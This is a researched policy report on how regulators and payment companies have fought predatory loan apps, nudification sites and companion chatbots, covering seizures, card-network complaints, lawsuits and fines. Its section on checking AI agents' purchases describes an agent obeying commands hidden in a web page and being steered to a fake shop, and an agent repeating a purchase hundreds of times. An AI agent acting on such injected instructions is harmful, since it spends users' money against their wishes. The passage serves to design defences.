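On 2 September 2022, the day India's central bank told lenders to pay borrowers directly, the Enforcement Directorate began searching the Bengaluru premises of three payment gateways, Razorpay, Paytm and Cashfree. It seized Rs 170 million from merchant and bank accounts of companies that it said Chinese nationals controlled, The Wire reported. The gateways said they were cooperating. On 19 October the agency searched five more premises, including Razorpay's, and seized another Rs 780 million, bringing the total to Rs 950 million (Enforcement Directorate, 2022). That is nearly twice the total lent by Toucolor and Truekindle, the unlicensed lenders in a separate case. It excludes the Rs 466.7 million that the agency froze at four gateways in mid-September, because that case concerned an investment app (The News Minute, *Chinese loan apps*).

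The operators had opened their accounts with forged documents, Indian directors who did not run the companies, and fake addresses. Checking whether an identity document looks genuine won't catch this kind of fraud. Mailing a code to the registered address and requiring the company to enter it would have exposed at least the fake addresses.

A seizure takes money the operator already has, while a ban like Nigeria's is supposed to stop it from earning more. An operator with a supply of false papers can open another account the week after a seizure. Seizures can also hurt borrowers, because some of the seized money is their repayments, and a collector who never received it may demand it again. Regulators should announce that anything paid into a frozen account counts as repaid.

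### How counterfeit sellers coped without their banks

Neither country published a before-and-after comparison that would show whether cutting off payments reduced abusive lending, and there seems to be no controlled study. Researchers have measured the effects of the same tactic in other illegal markets, starting with the counterfeit drugs, watches and software advertised in spam emails.

A card payment passes through the customer's bank and the seller's bank, which are connected by a network such as Visa or Mastercard. The seller's bank has to cover the loss if customers dispute their payments and the seller disappears, so few banks want risky sellers. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) investigated how few in *Click Trajectories*. They collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months in 2010, identified the sales organisations behind the websites, and attempted 120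 purchases from them, each with a new prepaid Visa card. Visa's system authorised 76 of the purchases, and the company that issued the cards could see each seller's bank.

Only 13 banks handled payments for the researchers' purchases, and three of them covered over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam, weighted by the amount of spam rather than by sales. Sellers could buy a new web address for under a dollar, but the researchers found nobody who would open a merchant account for such a business in less than five days. Further purchases over the next four months turned up only one new bank.

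Soon afterwards, companies whose brands the sellers copied began trying to shut down the sellers' merchant accounts. A company would buy from a counterfeit site and send the evidence to the card network, which identified the seller's bank and threatened it with fines. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) combined details of about 170 of these complaints with 429 purchases of their own from 40 sales organisations over two years. Nearly every account went out of use within 30 days of the complaint.

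The researchers then looked at what happened the next time they tried to buy from the same seller. These are the combined results for drugs and software:

| Result of the next purchase | After 185 accounts closed without a complaint | After 48 accounts closed following a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
| Went through a different bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
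| No later purchase succeeded | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks, but the last row barely differs between the two groups. Most of the sellers found another bank. Switching still cost them money, because banks that serve risky sellers typically withhold 10% of their revenue for three to six months, and a seller who left could forfeit more than $1 million.

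Complaints appear to have worked better against counterfeit software than against drugs. After complaints, no further purchase succeeded through six of the 16 software accounts, compared with four of the 32 drug accounts. These numbers are small, but sellers' messages also suggest that the software trade was suffering. One seller wrote on a Russian-language forum that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM is the trade's name for such software). A large software company had complained about every seller and then about each new account they opened, so a bank that took on one of these sellers could expect trouble within weeks. Complaints about drugs were less consistent.

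Sellers adapted in several ways, most of them expensive:

- Some phoned customers or demanded a scan of their identity card to weed out undercover buyers. One marketer said that only about 10% of his orders were now going through.
- Two software sellers stopped selling the complaining company's products and kept their banks, because only the owner of a brand could complain about copies of it.
- Many drug sellers described their sales as groceries or cosmetics. In 2010 close to 90% of drug payments carried the right category code, but by 2012 up to 70% carried a false one.
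- One software seller ran its payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain.

Attempts to switch to Western Union, electronic cheques or Bitcoin mostly failed. By 2016, new suppliers that McCoy (2016) described as "rogue payment facilitators" were providing counterfeit shops with card processing designed to survive complaints.

### PayPal and the attack-for-hire sites

Attack-for-hire sites let customers pay a few dollars to flood somebody else's website with traffic until it fails. Most customers paid through PayPal. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2017), a security news site, researchers posed as buyers on nearly two dozen of these sites to find their PayPal accounts, and PayPal began closing the accounts and seizing the balances. The average account then lasted three or four days, down from about a week. Several sites closed, while others opened new accounts as fast as they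 lost them.

A hacker later obtained the records of the largest site, vDOS, which let Brunt, Pandey and McCoy track its income month by month in *Booted*. In August 2015 its PayPal income fell by $12,458, or 44% of its recent average. Bitcoin payments rose by $6,360, making up about half of the loss. vDOS then tried other card processors, but income through them shrank from $18,167 that September to $1,700 the following June. Its total income fell from over $42,000 a month to just over $20,000, and its attacks from nearly 100,000 a month to under 60,000. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy studied the same records in *Undermining Cybercrime* and found that customers who had paid by regulated methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin.

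An anonymous commenter on KrebsOnSecurity disputed the fall in income. He wrote that PayPal had been seizing accounts for years, so the owners had never received more than half of the money recorded, but had kept all of their Bitcoin. He may be right about the owners' profits. But his objection doesn't apply to the fall of about 40% in attacks, which matters more to the people whose websites vDOS attacked. The researchers had records for only one site and incomplete data on attacks, so other causes could explain part of the fall in attacks.

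These results may apply only partly to loans. Someone buying cheap software or an attack on a rival can give up if paying becomes difficult, but a borrower whose boss has just had a call from a debt collector will pay however the collector demands, even into a stranger's personal account. Payment bans should therefore be better at stopping new loans than at stopping collection on old ones. A regulator could order gateways to stop a lender's payouts immediately and, for a few months, to route repayments into a supervised account that accepts only the principal, giving borrowers a safe way to settle.

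### The letter about nudification services

Customers of nudification websites can choose not to buy. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counts more than 200 tools that make fake nudes from an uploaded picture and over 1,700 paid services that make deepfakes to order, and it identifies Visa and Mastercard as companies that let sellers profit from them. In 2025 Gibson and colleagues examined 20 nudification websites in what *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) calls the first systematic audit of such services.

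On 22 August 2025, American attorneys general urged the main card networks and digital wallets, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, to "be more aggressive" in finding and removing such sellers (Payment Expert, 2025). Attorneys general from 47 states and territories joined the effort, which also included letters to search companies, according to their association, NAAG. The attorneys general asked the payment companies to explain how they identify sellers of these tools and to commit to doing more. Some sellers displayed the card companies' logos on their pages, according to a passage of the letter quoted in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which also lists cryptocurrency among the ways these sellers get paid.

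Unlike Nigeria's order, the letter was only a request. A procedure like the one that hurt the software counterfeiters would have made it stronger. Each month, an attorney general's office could buy the cheapest package from every known site, using a picture of a woman who does not exist, find out from the card issuer which bank the seller uses, and file a complaint. Indicator's 2025 count covered 85 sites. At $30 a purchase, testing them all monthly would cost $30,600 a year, less than one investigator's salary.

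Nudification sites already use some of the counterfeiters' tricks to disguise payments. In 2024 the Guardian traced payments for one such app, ClothOff, to a London company that claimed to sell products for architects. A bank that checks only the paperwork would miss this, but a test purchase still reveals where the money went. The disguise also makes a complaint easier, because lying about the nature of a sale breaks the card networks' rules regardless of the local law on deepfakes.

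A customer who subscribes through an app from Apple's App Store usually pays Apple, so her bank sees a payment to Apple and can't tell which seller to investigate. Only Apple and Google can stop payments made through their stores, and they can simply remove the app.

### What happened at Civitai

Civitai is a website where people share open-weight image models, including small add-on files that teach a model to draw a particular person. Journalists had criticised it since 2023 for hosting files that people used to make sexual images of real women. In May 2025 its card processor stopped serving it. Civitai said this was because the site allowed AI-generated sexual images, which it said were legal and moderated. That spring it also banned models of real people, and told users that specialist payment companies would not continue negotiating without the ban.

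A payment company got the models banned within weeks, after two years of bad publicity had failed to. But *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* reports that the publication 404 Media found users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing models. A company that depends on subscription income will change its rules to keep it, but those rules apply only on its own site.

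### AI applications that need no payments

| Application | How money reaches the maker | What a payment ban would do |
|---|---|---|
| Nudification website | Cards and cryptocurrency | Drive away many customers, though some would switch to cryptocurrency |
| Nudification app in an official store | Purchases through Apple or Google | Little that removing the app would not do |
| Companion chatbot | Mostly subscriptions | Threaten the whole business, including its harmless users |
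| Free chatbot or image tool from a large company | Adverts, or the company's other products | Almost nothing |
| Open-weight model on a user's own computer | None | Nothing |
| Open-source AI agent | None, or donations | Nothing to the software, but payment companies can check what it spends |

*From Celebrities to Anyone* studied people who make and exchange fake nudes on the message board 4chan. They can do this with free software, without paying a seller. Cutting off payments to the paid sites would still help, because those sites serve people without the skill to run a model themselves, such as most teenagers.

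For a companion chatbot, a complete payment ban makes sense only as the penalty for ignoring a regulator's order. A company that lost its subscription income might keep the chatbot running for free and fund it with adverts, which would give it more reason to keep users talking.

### Checking what an AI agent buys

An AI agent may make a purchase its user didn't want, even from an honest seller. It may misunderstand the user, buy the same thing repeatedly, or obey commands hidden in a web page. Payment companies see the transaction before the money moves, so they can stop some of these purchases.

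In April 2025 Mastercard and Visa each announced a system that gives an AI agent a substitute for the user's card number. The substitute works only for that agent, and the user can limit what the agent spends. Google published a more detailed scheme that September, the Agent Payments Protocol, which relies on signed records called mandates. If the user is present, she signs a mandate for the exact basket and price. If she wants the agent to buy later without her, she signs one in advance that sets conditions, such as a maximum price, and the agent may buy only when they are met. The payment company also learns that an agent was involved, which helps in a later dispute.

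A mandate proves what the user allowed, but it doesn't prevent fraud within those limits. Suppose she authorises running shoes for up to $100, and a malicious page steers the agent to a fake shop that charges $95. Every signature is valid, but she loses her money. The substitute card number helps more here, because the card company can refuse a newly opened shop or ask her to approve any seller she has never used.

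Limits must also cover total spending. An agent with a $50 limit on each purchase and no daily limit could spend $25,000 if it repeated itself 500 times, as Chris Boyd's assistant did with messages.

None of this protects a user who pastes her ordinary card number into an agent such as OpenClaw, because the purchase looks like any other online purchase to the card company. Agents can also pay in cryptocurrency. In 2025 the American exchange Coinbase released a system that lets software pay websites directly in digital dollars, and these payments usually can't be reversed. Agents that people can download and modify will always have ways around the checks, so the safest arrangement is a separate prepaid balance that the user can afford to lose.

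### Payment companies as censors

Civitai's payment processor objected to legal sexual images, and Civitai removed models of real people only when it needed new payment partners. This is an uncomfortable precedent because a handful of companies handle most card payments, voters have no say over them, and a business they cut off may have nowhere to appeal.

The issue reached a wider public in July 2025, when Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, banned content that might break the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed a number of sexual games. A smaller shop, itch.io, hid its adult games and books from search while it reviewed them. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, had been pressing payment companies to act over games that depicted rape and incest. After the outcry, Mastercard said that it had not evaluated any game and allowed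 all lawful purchases. Steam's owner, Valve, said that Mastercard had not contacted it directly, but that processors had cited Mastercard's rule about damage to its brand. Developers could not tell which company had made the decision, so they could not ask it to reconsider.

Sex workers have been cut off from payments for much longer. *Safer Digital Intimacy For Sex Workers And Beyond* (2024) reports that payment apps freeze their money or close their accounts whether or not the service they sell is legal, and that American law does not require this. Nobody outside the companies knows how they choose whom to drop, but researchers suspect that they look at keywords in payment notes, patterns of payments and the people a customer deals with. American banks also close sex workers' accounts and often keep the money.

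Americans have already argued about this tactic in lending. In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and processors whose customers it suspected of fraud, including online payday lenders. Lenders and many Republicans objected that the operation scared banks into dropping lawful businesses, and the department ended it in 2017. In August 2025, fifteen days before the attorneys general wrote their letter, President Trump ordered bank regulators to stop treating "reputation risk" as grounds for criticising a bank, and to look for banks that had refused customers over politics, religion or lawful business, a practice known as debanking.

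A bank can follow both the order and the letter where the law clearly bans the product. At the time, however, American federal law made it a crime to publish fake nudes of real people without consent but did not ban selling software that makes them. A bank that tried to follow both documents would have had trouble deciding whether to cut off payments for a general image tool.

Critics usually propose remedies that resemble the Santa Clara Principles, which civil society groups wrote in 2018 for social media companies. Under those principles, a company should publish how much it removes, tell the affected person why, and allow an appeal. Payment companies also hold their customers' money, so a company that drops a lawful customer should have to return the balance within a fixed time, after deducting refunds.

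Nigeria's order covered lenders that were only under investigation, so a company could be cut off from payments before anyone had found it guilty. That may be justified for a few weeks when an operator is likely to empty its accounts and disappear, but a longer ban should require a published finding that the company can challenge.

Requiring a court or regulator to rule on every website would be too slow, because the software counterfeiters gave up only when complaints followed them to each new account. Regulators could avoid the delay by ruling on the conduct instead. Once a court or regulator has ruled that selling a tool that undresses the person in a test photo is unlawful, a card network could within days drop any other site whose tool does the same, send the seller the evidence, and let an independent reviewer hear an appeal.

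## Pursuing operators and stopping their return

An operator that loses its app listing and its payment account can start again under another name, as long as the people behind it are free and still have money. Regulators and police therefore also pursued the companies and the people behind them, with fines, raids, arrests and licence cancellations. Many of the fines were small compared with what an operator could earn by carrying on.

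### Soko Loan, from complaint to raid

Soko Loan lent to Nigerians without collateral, but borrowers had to let the company debit their bank accounts, and its app could read their contacts. One borrower said that when his account was short on the due date, the company messaged people in his contacts about him. In November 2019 a law firm complained on a client's behalf to the National Information Technology Development Agency, which enforced Nigeria's data protection rules at the time. *NITDA Fine SokoLoan N10m for Privacy Invasion* (Umar, 2021) gives the agency's account of what followed.

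Investigators confirmed that the contacts had received the messages, and tried to persuade Soko to stop. When that failed, they obtained an order freezing the money in one of its bank accounts. Soko rebranded and told customers to pay into its other accounts. Twenty-one months after the law firm's complaint, in August 2021, the agency fined the company 10 million naira (then about $24,000). It also banned further messages to contacts until Soko complied with the rules, put the company under supervision for nine months, and asked the police to consider charges against its executives.

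Nigeria's rules let the agency fine a company of Soko's size 2% of its yearly revenue or 10 million naira, whichever was greater. Soko's fine was 10 million naira, so either its revenue was below 500 million naira or the agency did not use the percentage. Most Nigerian digital lenders charged 20 to 28% interest a month on loans of 5,000 to 150,000 naira, according to Condia's *Nigerian fintechs to block predatory digital money lenders*. At 25%, a month's interest on 800 loans of 50,000 naira would cover the fine, before defaults and running costs.

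Soko kept lending. In June 2022 the journalist David Hundeyin revealed that its registered address was fictitious and that it had no licence from the central bank. That August, 33 months after the law firm's complaint, the consumer protection commission, the FCCPC, raided the company in Lagos. National Daily's *FG orders Flutterwave, Paystack, others to block Soko, other loan service providers* reported that a court had authorised the commission to search premises and seize property. The commission's head, Babatunde Irukera, said Soko had many apps and brand names and a significant share of the online lending market.

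On the day of the raid, the commission told payment companies to drop such lenders and ordered Google to remove four more apps: Maxi Credit, Here4U, ChaCha and SoftPay. It had found that lenders created them to get round its earlier orders, according to Daily Trust's *FG orders network providers, fintechs to stop services to loan sharks*. The commission did not say in its statement which lender ran which app. Some may have belonged to Soko, which had already rebranded once, and others to the lenders the commission had raided in March. In the March raids, it shut down six operations, including GoCash, Okash and EasyCredit, and froze their bank accounts. It also told Apple and Google to remove their apps, but Condia found in August that people could still download them.

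The order against a single account probably did more harm than good, because it warned Soko that investigators were looking at its money and left the other accounts open. A search can reveal the accounts and app names that an operator keeps in reserve. The Nigerian authorities would have done better to search first, then take a single day to freeze every account and remove every app they had found.

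### Fines and arrests in other countries

Kenya's data protection commissioner fined the lender Whitepath 5 million shillings, about $37,000, in April 2023 after nearly 150 complaints. That September the commissioner fined Mulla Pride, which ran the apps KeCredit and Faircash, 2,975,000 shillings, about $20,000. Mulla Pride had used contact details from third parties to send threatening messages and make threatening calls. Kenyan law caps such fines at 5 million shillings or 1% of yearly turnover, whichever is lower, whereas the Nigerian rule took the greater of its two figures. A Kenyan lender with a turnover of 100 million shillings can therefore be fined at most 1 million, about $7,700, regardless of how many people it threatens.

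In the Philippines, the privacy commission warned in 2019 that executives of the lenders it was investigating could go to prison. The Securities and Exchange Commission's rules on unfair debt collection, from the same year, set a lending company's fine for a first offence at only 25,000 pesos, about $500. A company can lose its licence for repeated offences, which is a much heavier penalty for a lender that plans to stay in business. Delisha, the lender with four hidden apps, lost its licence, but only after operating them for years.

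Indian police can arrest people but rarely do. By June 2026, Cyberabad police had filed charges in 18 of the 661 loan app cases they had registered since 2022, closed 478 and were still investigating 165, according to Desai. These figures add up to 661, so police seem to have closed the 478 cases without charging anybody. They had arrested 24 people and traced 45 suspects outside the state of Telangana, where they have to rely on other police forces.

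The effect of an arrest depends on whom the police catch. The collector police arrested after Sandeep Korgaonkar's death was probably easy to replace, since the work needs only a phone, a script and a list of contacts. Indian investigators took about four years to arrest the owners of Toucolor and Truekindle, who supplied the money and took the profits.

### How operators come back

The easiest way for an operator to return is to rename its app, as Soko did while under investigation. A new name separates the app from its bad reviews and from any blocklist that doesn't record its owner. Collectors can still pursue the old loans, because they don't need an app to do so.

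Operators can also bypass the app stores, as Nigerian lenders did by giving out their apps as installation files. The FCCPC said it would trace the companies hosting any apps outside Google's store and have the apps disabled, but an operator can move the file to another host and send out a new link on WhatsApp or Telegram.

In August 2025 Google announced that most Android phones would accept an app only if Google had verified its developer's identity, even when the app came from outside the store. The rule would start in September 2026 with Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. It could make sideloading harder for operators who hide their identities. Google later promised a way for experienced users to install unverified apps, and scammers who persuade people to click through warnings would presumably try to talk them through that too. Operators could also pay other people to verify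 for them, though each new identity would cost money and give investigators a person to question.

A nudification service on Telegram does not need an installation file. ClothOff, one of the best-known services, had been removed from both app stores and most social networks, but people could still use it on the web and through a Telegram bot, according to TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake porn*. A bot is an account in the messaging app that is run by software, so users can send it a photo as they would to a friend. Telegram can delete the bot, but the operator can create another within minutes.

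Owners abroad are the hardest to pursue because a court may be unable to make them appear. A New Jersey teenager is suing over a fake nude that she says a classmate made with ClothOff in 2023. Her complaint names a company in the British Virgin Islands and two people in Minsk, Belarus, Indicator reported. San Francisco's city attorney had already sued over ClothOff and attributed it to Sol Ecom, a Florida company with an address in Los Angeles. The two suits name different owners, perhaps because they describe different parts of one network or because one of them is wrong.

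### Tying clones to one owner

Bellingcat's *Meta's Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) shows in unusual detail how investigators can connect clones. Bellingcat, which investigates using publicly available records, looked into CrushAI, a set of nudification services that also traded under other names, including Crushmate. Crushmate's app store listings described it as a chatbot offering emotional support, but its adverts on Facebook and Instagram invited people to upload a photo and "erase clothes".

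Bellingcat found at least 23 web domains using the Crushmate name, most of them registered on two days in 2024. Other domains had different names but almost identical pages. The investigators combined several clues of quite different strength.

| Clue | What it showed about CrushAI | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Google Analytics tag, which counts a site's visitors | Sites under several names carried the same tag | Someone who copies a page may copy its tag too |
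| Domain registration | One record that nobody had hidden named a Hong Kong company, Joy Timeline, which had 158 domains in all | Most owners hide these records |
| App package name | A related app's package name contained the name of a second Hong Kong company, Soul friendship | A developer can choose any unused name |
| Business address | Both companies used the same two addresses | The addresses belonged to firms that provide offices for many companies |
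| Shareholders | The same two people owned both companies, each holding 90% of one and 10% of the other | An owner can use someone else's name |
| Trademark file | A third company, in Wuhan, had applied for the Crushmate name and attached screenshots of its payments | It might have had a licence from the real owner |

The shareholder records are the strongest evidence, and the shared addresses would mean little without them. One clue came from the contact details that EU law requires Apple to verify and publish for companies that sell apps in Europe. When Bellingcat changed the country code in an app's web address from the United States to the Netherlands, the page showed the developer's address, phone number and company number. Other governments could help investigators by requiring the same disclosure.

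Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) used domain records and similar web pages to connect four nudification services, ClothOff, Nudify, Undress and DrawNudes. Loan apps leave comparable traces. Lookout found code shared within small groups of them, and the accounts that collect repayments can connect apps that share no code. Unlike journalists, police and regulators can often demand bank records, so they should be able to link clones with more certainty than Bellingcat did.

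### Meta's suit over CrushAI

In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline in Hong Kong, alleging that it had placed more than 87,000 adverts that broke Meta's rules. CNN reported the allegation that Joy Timeline had used at least 170 business accounts and more than 135 Facebook pages to do so. That averages about 500 adverts per account, so closing one account would have removed very little. Meta's *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2025) describes repeated removals followed by repeated attempts to get the adverts back. Some nudify advertisers used harmless pictures to get past Meta's nudity detection, and others registered new domains as soon as Meta blocked the old ones.

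Meta asked the court to bar Joy Timeline from placing adverts for nudification apps on its platforms and to award $289,200 in damages. Part of the money would cover investigating the adverts and answering regulators' questions about them. A screenshot in Crushmate's trademark file shows 4,563 payments, and all the visible ones were for $9.99. If every payment was for that amount, Crushmate took in $45,584 in about seven months. Meta's claim is more than six times that, although the payments cover only one app and stop before many of the adverts ran.

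Winning the case would not have closed the sites, since the injunction concerned only advertising. By the time Bellingcat published its findings that month, the CrushAI sites it had found were offline or showed a maintenance notice. A person who replied from Crushmate's support address but would not identify themselves said the team had disbanded months before the United States passed the Take It Down Act, the 2025 law that makes publishing fake nudes a federal crime. Joy Timeline had bought new domains as recently as May, though none appeared to host a nudification site.

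Meta also began sharing the web addresses of nudification services with other technology companies and had passed on more than 3,800 by June 2025. But in 2026 AI Forensics still counted nearly as many adverts for disguised nudification apps as Meta had blamed on Joy Timeline.

### San Francisco's suit against the websites

Most punishments for fake nudes have fallen on the people who make or share them. Fortune (2024) reported that in the summer of 2024 a court in Spain sentenced 15 schoolchildren to a year's probation over AI-generated nudes of their classmates, while the tool they had used stayed online. That August the San Francisco city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 of the world's most-visited nudification websites under California's unfair competition law. He asked the court to close the sites and ban the operators from opening similar ones.

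The San Francisco City Attorney's office first had to find out whom it was suing. Search engines and payment companies that the sites relied on helped it trace the operators, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*. By March 2025, the office's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025) attributed 22 sites to ten named defendants in the United States, Britain, Estonia, Spain and China, and allowed for 50 more whose names were unknown. One British company allegedly ran five sites. Two Estonian companies, each with its own site, shared a registered address and a contact address.

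The first result came in May 2025. Briver, a New Mexico company that had run two of the sites, agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on running any website that makes such images, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). The ban also covers Briver's owners, who would break it by opening a site under any name, so it is much better than an order against a particular web address. Some of the companies that register and manage web addresses also helped voluntarily, and ten of the most-visited sites had gone offline or become unreachable from California.

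Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that by February 2026 his office had settled with two defendants. It also expected default judgments against at least three others, which a court gives when a defendant doesn't respond. Eighteen months after the case began, the office was still trying to deliver the lawsuit to one defendant. The number of sites closed "at least in California" had risen by only one, to 11.

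A default judgment against an absent foreign company may still be useful, because the companies that supply it may be within the court's reach. An expert quoted by Fortune said that orders affecting domain registrars, hosting companies and payment processors could close a site even if its owner never came to court. The weakness is that a site may block only Californians and remain open to everyone else.

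The suit does not seem to have deterred ClothOff. A former employee told the German magazine Der Spiegel that its operators "seem unimpressed by the lawsuit" and had been buying other nudification services (Belanger, 2025, *Nudify app’s plan to dominate deepfake porn hinges on Reddit, docs show*). If so, closing smaller competitors may have helped ClothOff by making them cheaper to buy.

American prosecutors have gone further against sites that publish fake nudes, which they can charge under the Take It Down Act. In a 2026 case, the U.S. Department of Justice seized the domains of such sites with a federal warrant and help from the French authorities. Investigators also arrested a suspect in Nice and seized cryptocurrency, according to ThaiCERT's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Deepfake Non-Consensual Intimate Image Websites*. Cole's (2026) *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* reports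 that New York's district attorney seized 12 more sites in September, which together had sexual images of 1,200 people. Operators can easily replace a seized domain, but losing their money or being arrested sets them back much more.

### Replika and Character.AI

The companies behind the big companion chatbots have public names and offices, so regulators and families have had no trouble finding them. They have had difficulty getting the companies to change their products.

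Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to suspend its service in the country in February 2023, citing risks to children. It found that Replika's developer, Luka, had no legal basis for processing users' data and no system to stop children from using the service, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). The authority allowed Replika back that June on conditions. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million and ordered the company to bring its data processing into line with EU law. In its announcement, the authority mentioned a pending court challenge to the decision and a new investigation into how Luka had trained its model.

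The suspension was probably more useful than the fine. It took effect at once and cut Luka off from its Italian customers until it made changes, while the fine came more than two years later. Neither measure closed Replika or was meant to. Luka has a business to protect, so a regulator can bargain with it, which would be pointless with ClothOff.

Character.AI shows how a product can outlast the company that made it. The company settled several lawsuits over harm to teenagers in early 2026, including Megan Garcia's, and filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) shows that it was seeking to sell or license all or most of its assets. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the first bidder for its app and user data, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed on 13 November.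 The next day, Character.AI chose the new company's $10 million offer as the opening bid and tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. The judge approved the bid on condition that Character.AI name the backer, which turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Forty-two attorneys general objected to the Character.ai sale. They said the data included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's 48-page draft contract left out all nine conditions that state officials had earlier set for protecting users.

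Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) put the cash portion at $24.7 million. Disney separately won some of Character.ai's legal claims and a licence to some of its intellectual property for $20 million. Smirks and Pangs will get the website, apps and AI models, and adult users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The sale excludes under-18s' accounts. If the court approves the sale at its hearing on 7 and 8 December, Character.ai expects to complete it around the end of the month, and the chatbots will continue to operate under a new owner.

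American bankruptcy sales generally free the buyer from claims against the old company, so the lawsuits that made Character.AI pay for its past conduct may not bind whoever runs the chatbots next. This somewhat resembles a loan app returning under a new name, except that the sale happens in public before a judge, who has already refused to let the owner stay hidden. The judge could also make the buyer accept duties to users, such as checking ages and keeping the safety measures. The attorneys general asked for conditions about data because the sale involved data, but the conversations new users will have with the chatbots deserve at least as much attention.

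### When a penalty costs more than starting again

Restarting a nudification app is cheap. Each of the two Hong Kong companies linked to CrushAI had issued shares worth HK$100, or about $13. Google charges $25 to open a developer account. Most of the remaining cost used to come from writing the software, designing the pages and making the adverts.

AI tools cut the cost of relaunching an app under a new name. An operator can have a coding tool rewrite the old app and use other AI tools to draw a logo, write the store listing in several languages, produce the adverts and answer customers. The operator also pays nothing to develop the model inside the app, because they can take an open-weight one that somebody else has already adapted.

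Crushmate's payments averaged about $210 a day. Suppose that relaunching such an app costs $5,000, mostly in programmers' wages, and that the new version earns $210 a day from the start:

5,000 ÷ 210 = about 24 days to recover the cost

If AI tools cut the cost of relaunching to $500, the operator recovers it in less than three days. If an app store removed each clone after two weeks, the operator would lose money at the original cost but make about $2,400 per clone at the lower one. Both costs are invented, and a real operator would need to buy adverts and wait for customers. Still, as relaunching gets cheaper, stores have to remove clones proportionally faster, and they are unlikely to become ten times faster.

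Loan app operators benefit less from cheap software because they still need money to lend and people to collect it. AI may eventually reduce the need for collectors, since software can already send threatening messages and make calls.

AI also helps operators hide the links between their apps and sites. Joy Timeline and Soul friendship had websites with nearly identical "About Us" pages, and many CrushAI sites shared a layout. A careful operator can now have an AI tool write a different page and different code for every clone. This would weaken the comparisons of code and design that Lookout and Bellingcat used, and Meta's software for finding copied adverts. Investigators will have to depend more on bank accounts, company shareholders and the identity documents behind developer accounts, which an operator can't produce as easily.

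Fines have to allow for the chance that the operator never pays. If an operator expects to earn $45,000 from an app and has a one in five chance of being caught and made to pay, a fine has to exceed $225,000 to make the venture a bad bet:

45,000 ÷ 0.2 = 225,000

Briver's $100,000 and all the African fines above would fall short on these figures. Confiscating earnings helps, but on its own it only returns a caught operator to where it started. The penalties that clearly outweighed the cost of relaunching were seizing the operator's capital, as India did, putting an owner in custody, and taking away a licence the owner needed. Nigeria's 2025 regulations went some way in this direction, with fines of up to 100 million naira or 1% of turnover and bans of up to five years for directors, until the court suspended them.

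A ban on a person works only if someone checks for that person, so app stores, gateways and domain registrars could share a list of people and companies that courts have banned, and refuse them whatever the new app is called. The list would need an appeal process, and courts would have to be careful about whom they put on it. Listing Toucolor's directors would have punished the two employees who fronted for its owners and missed the owners. Starting with whoever controls the account that receives the money would be safer.

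Pursuing operators is slow, so it can't replace takedowns. San Francisco took 18 months to reach two settlements, and an unchecked nudification site could have served a very large number of users in that time. Takedowns can also speed up the search for the owner. Each time Apple or Google removes a nudification app, it could give the authorities the developer's identity documents, the account that received the earnings, and the names of all other apps that use the same account.

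## Judging whether a crackdown worked and what it cost

Regulators in Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines announced large falls in abuse after they acted against loan apps. Each figure came from a regulator involved in the crackdown, not from a survey of borrowers. Regulators also rarely measured side effects, such as the loans that honest lenders stopped making.

### Nigeria's 80% and Kenya's 75%

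Babatunde Irukera, then head of Nigeria's consumer protection commission (FCCPC), said in December 2023 that the commission had cut harassing and defamatory messages from digital lenders by 80%, according to Nairametrics' *FCCPC reports 80% drop in loan app harassment*. The article gives no counts or starting date for the comparison. Nobody outside the lenders can count the messages they send, so the figure probably came from complaints. One reader commented that the threats had continued, some of them before the due date, and that most of the banned apps were back under new names.

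About six weeks later the commission itself reported an upsurge in violations. *FCCPC raises alarm as loan apps continue to violate its regulation* (Akintaro, 2024) reports that the commission's acting head, Adamu Abdullahi, thought a rise in defaults might have set off the harassment and noted that demand for loans is high at that time of year. Both statements could be true if abuse fell during 2023 and then rose after Christmas. But a regulator can't tell a lasting fall from a seasonal one unless it compares the same months in different years.

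In May 2024, Kenya's data protection commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, and the lenders' own association said that harassment and debt shaming (embarrassing borrowers by telling other people about their debts) had fallen by 75%. They credited a 2021 law that let the central bank strike off lenders who misused borrowers' information. The association's chairman, Kevin Mutiso, called debt shaming "nearly eradicated", according to Capital Business' *Debt shaming among digital lenders down 75pc on new law*. They too gave a percentage without the underlying numbers.

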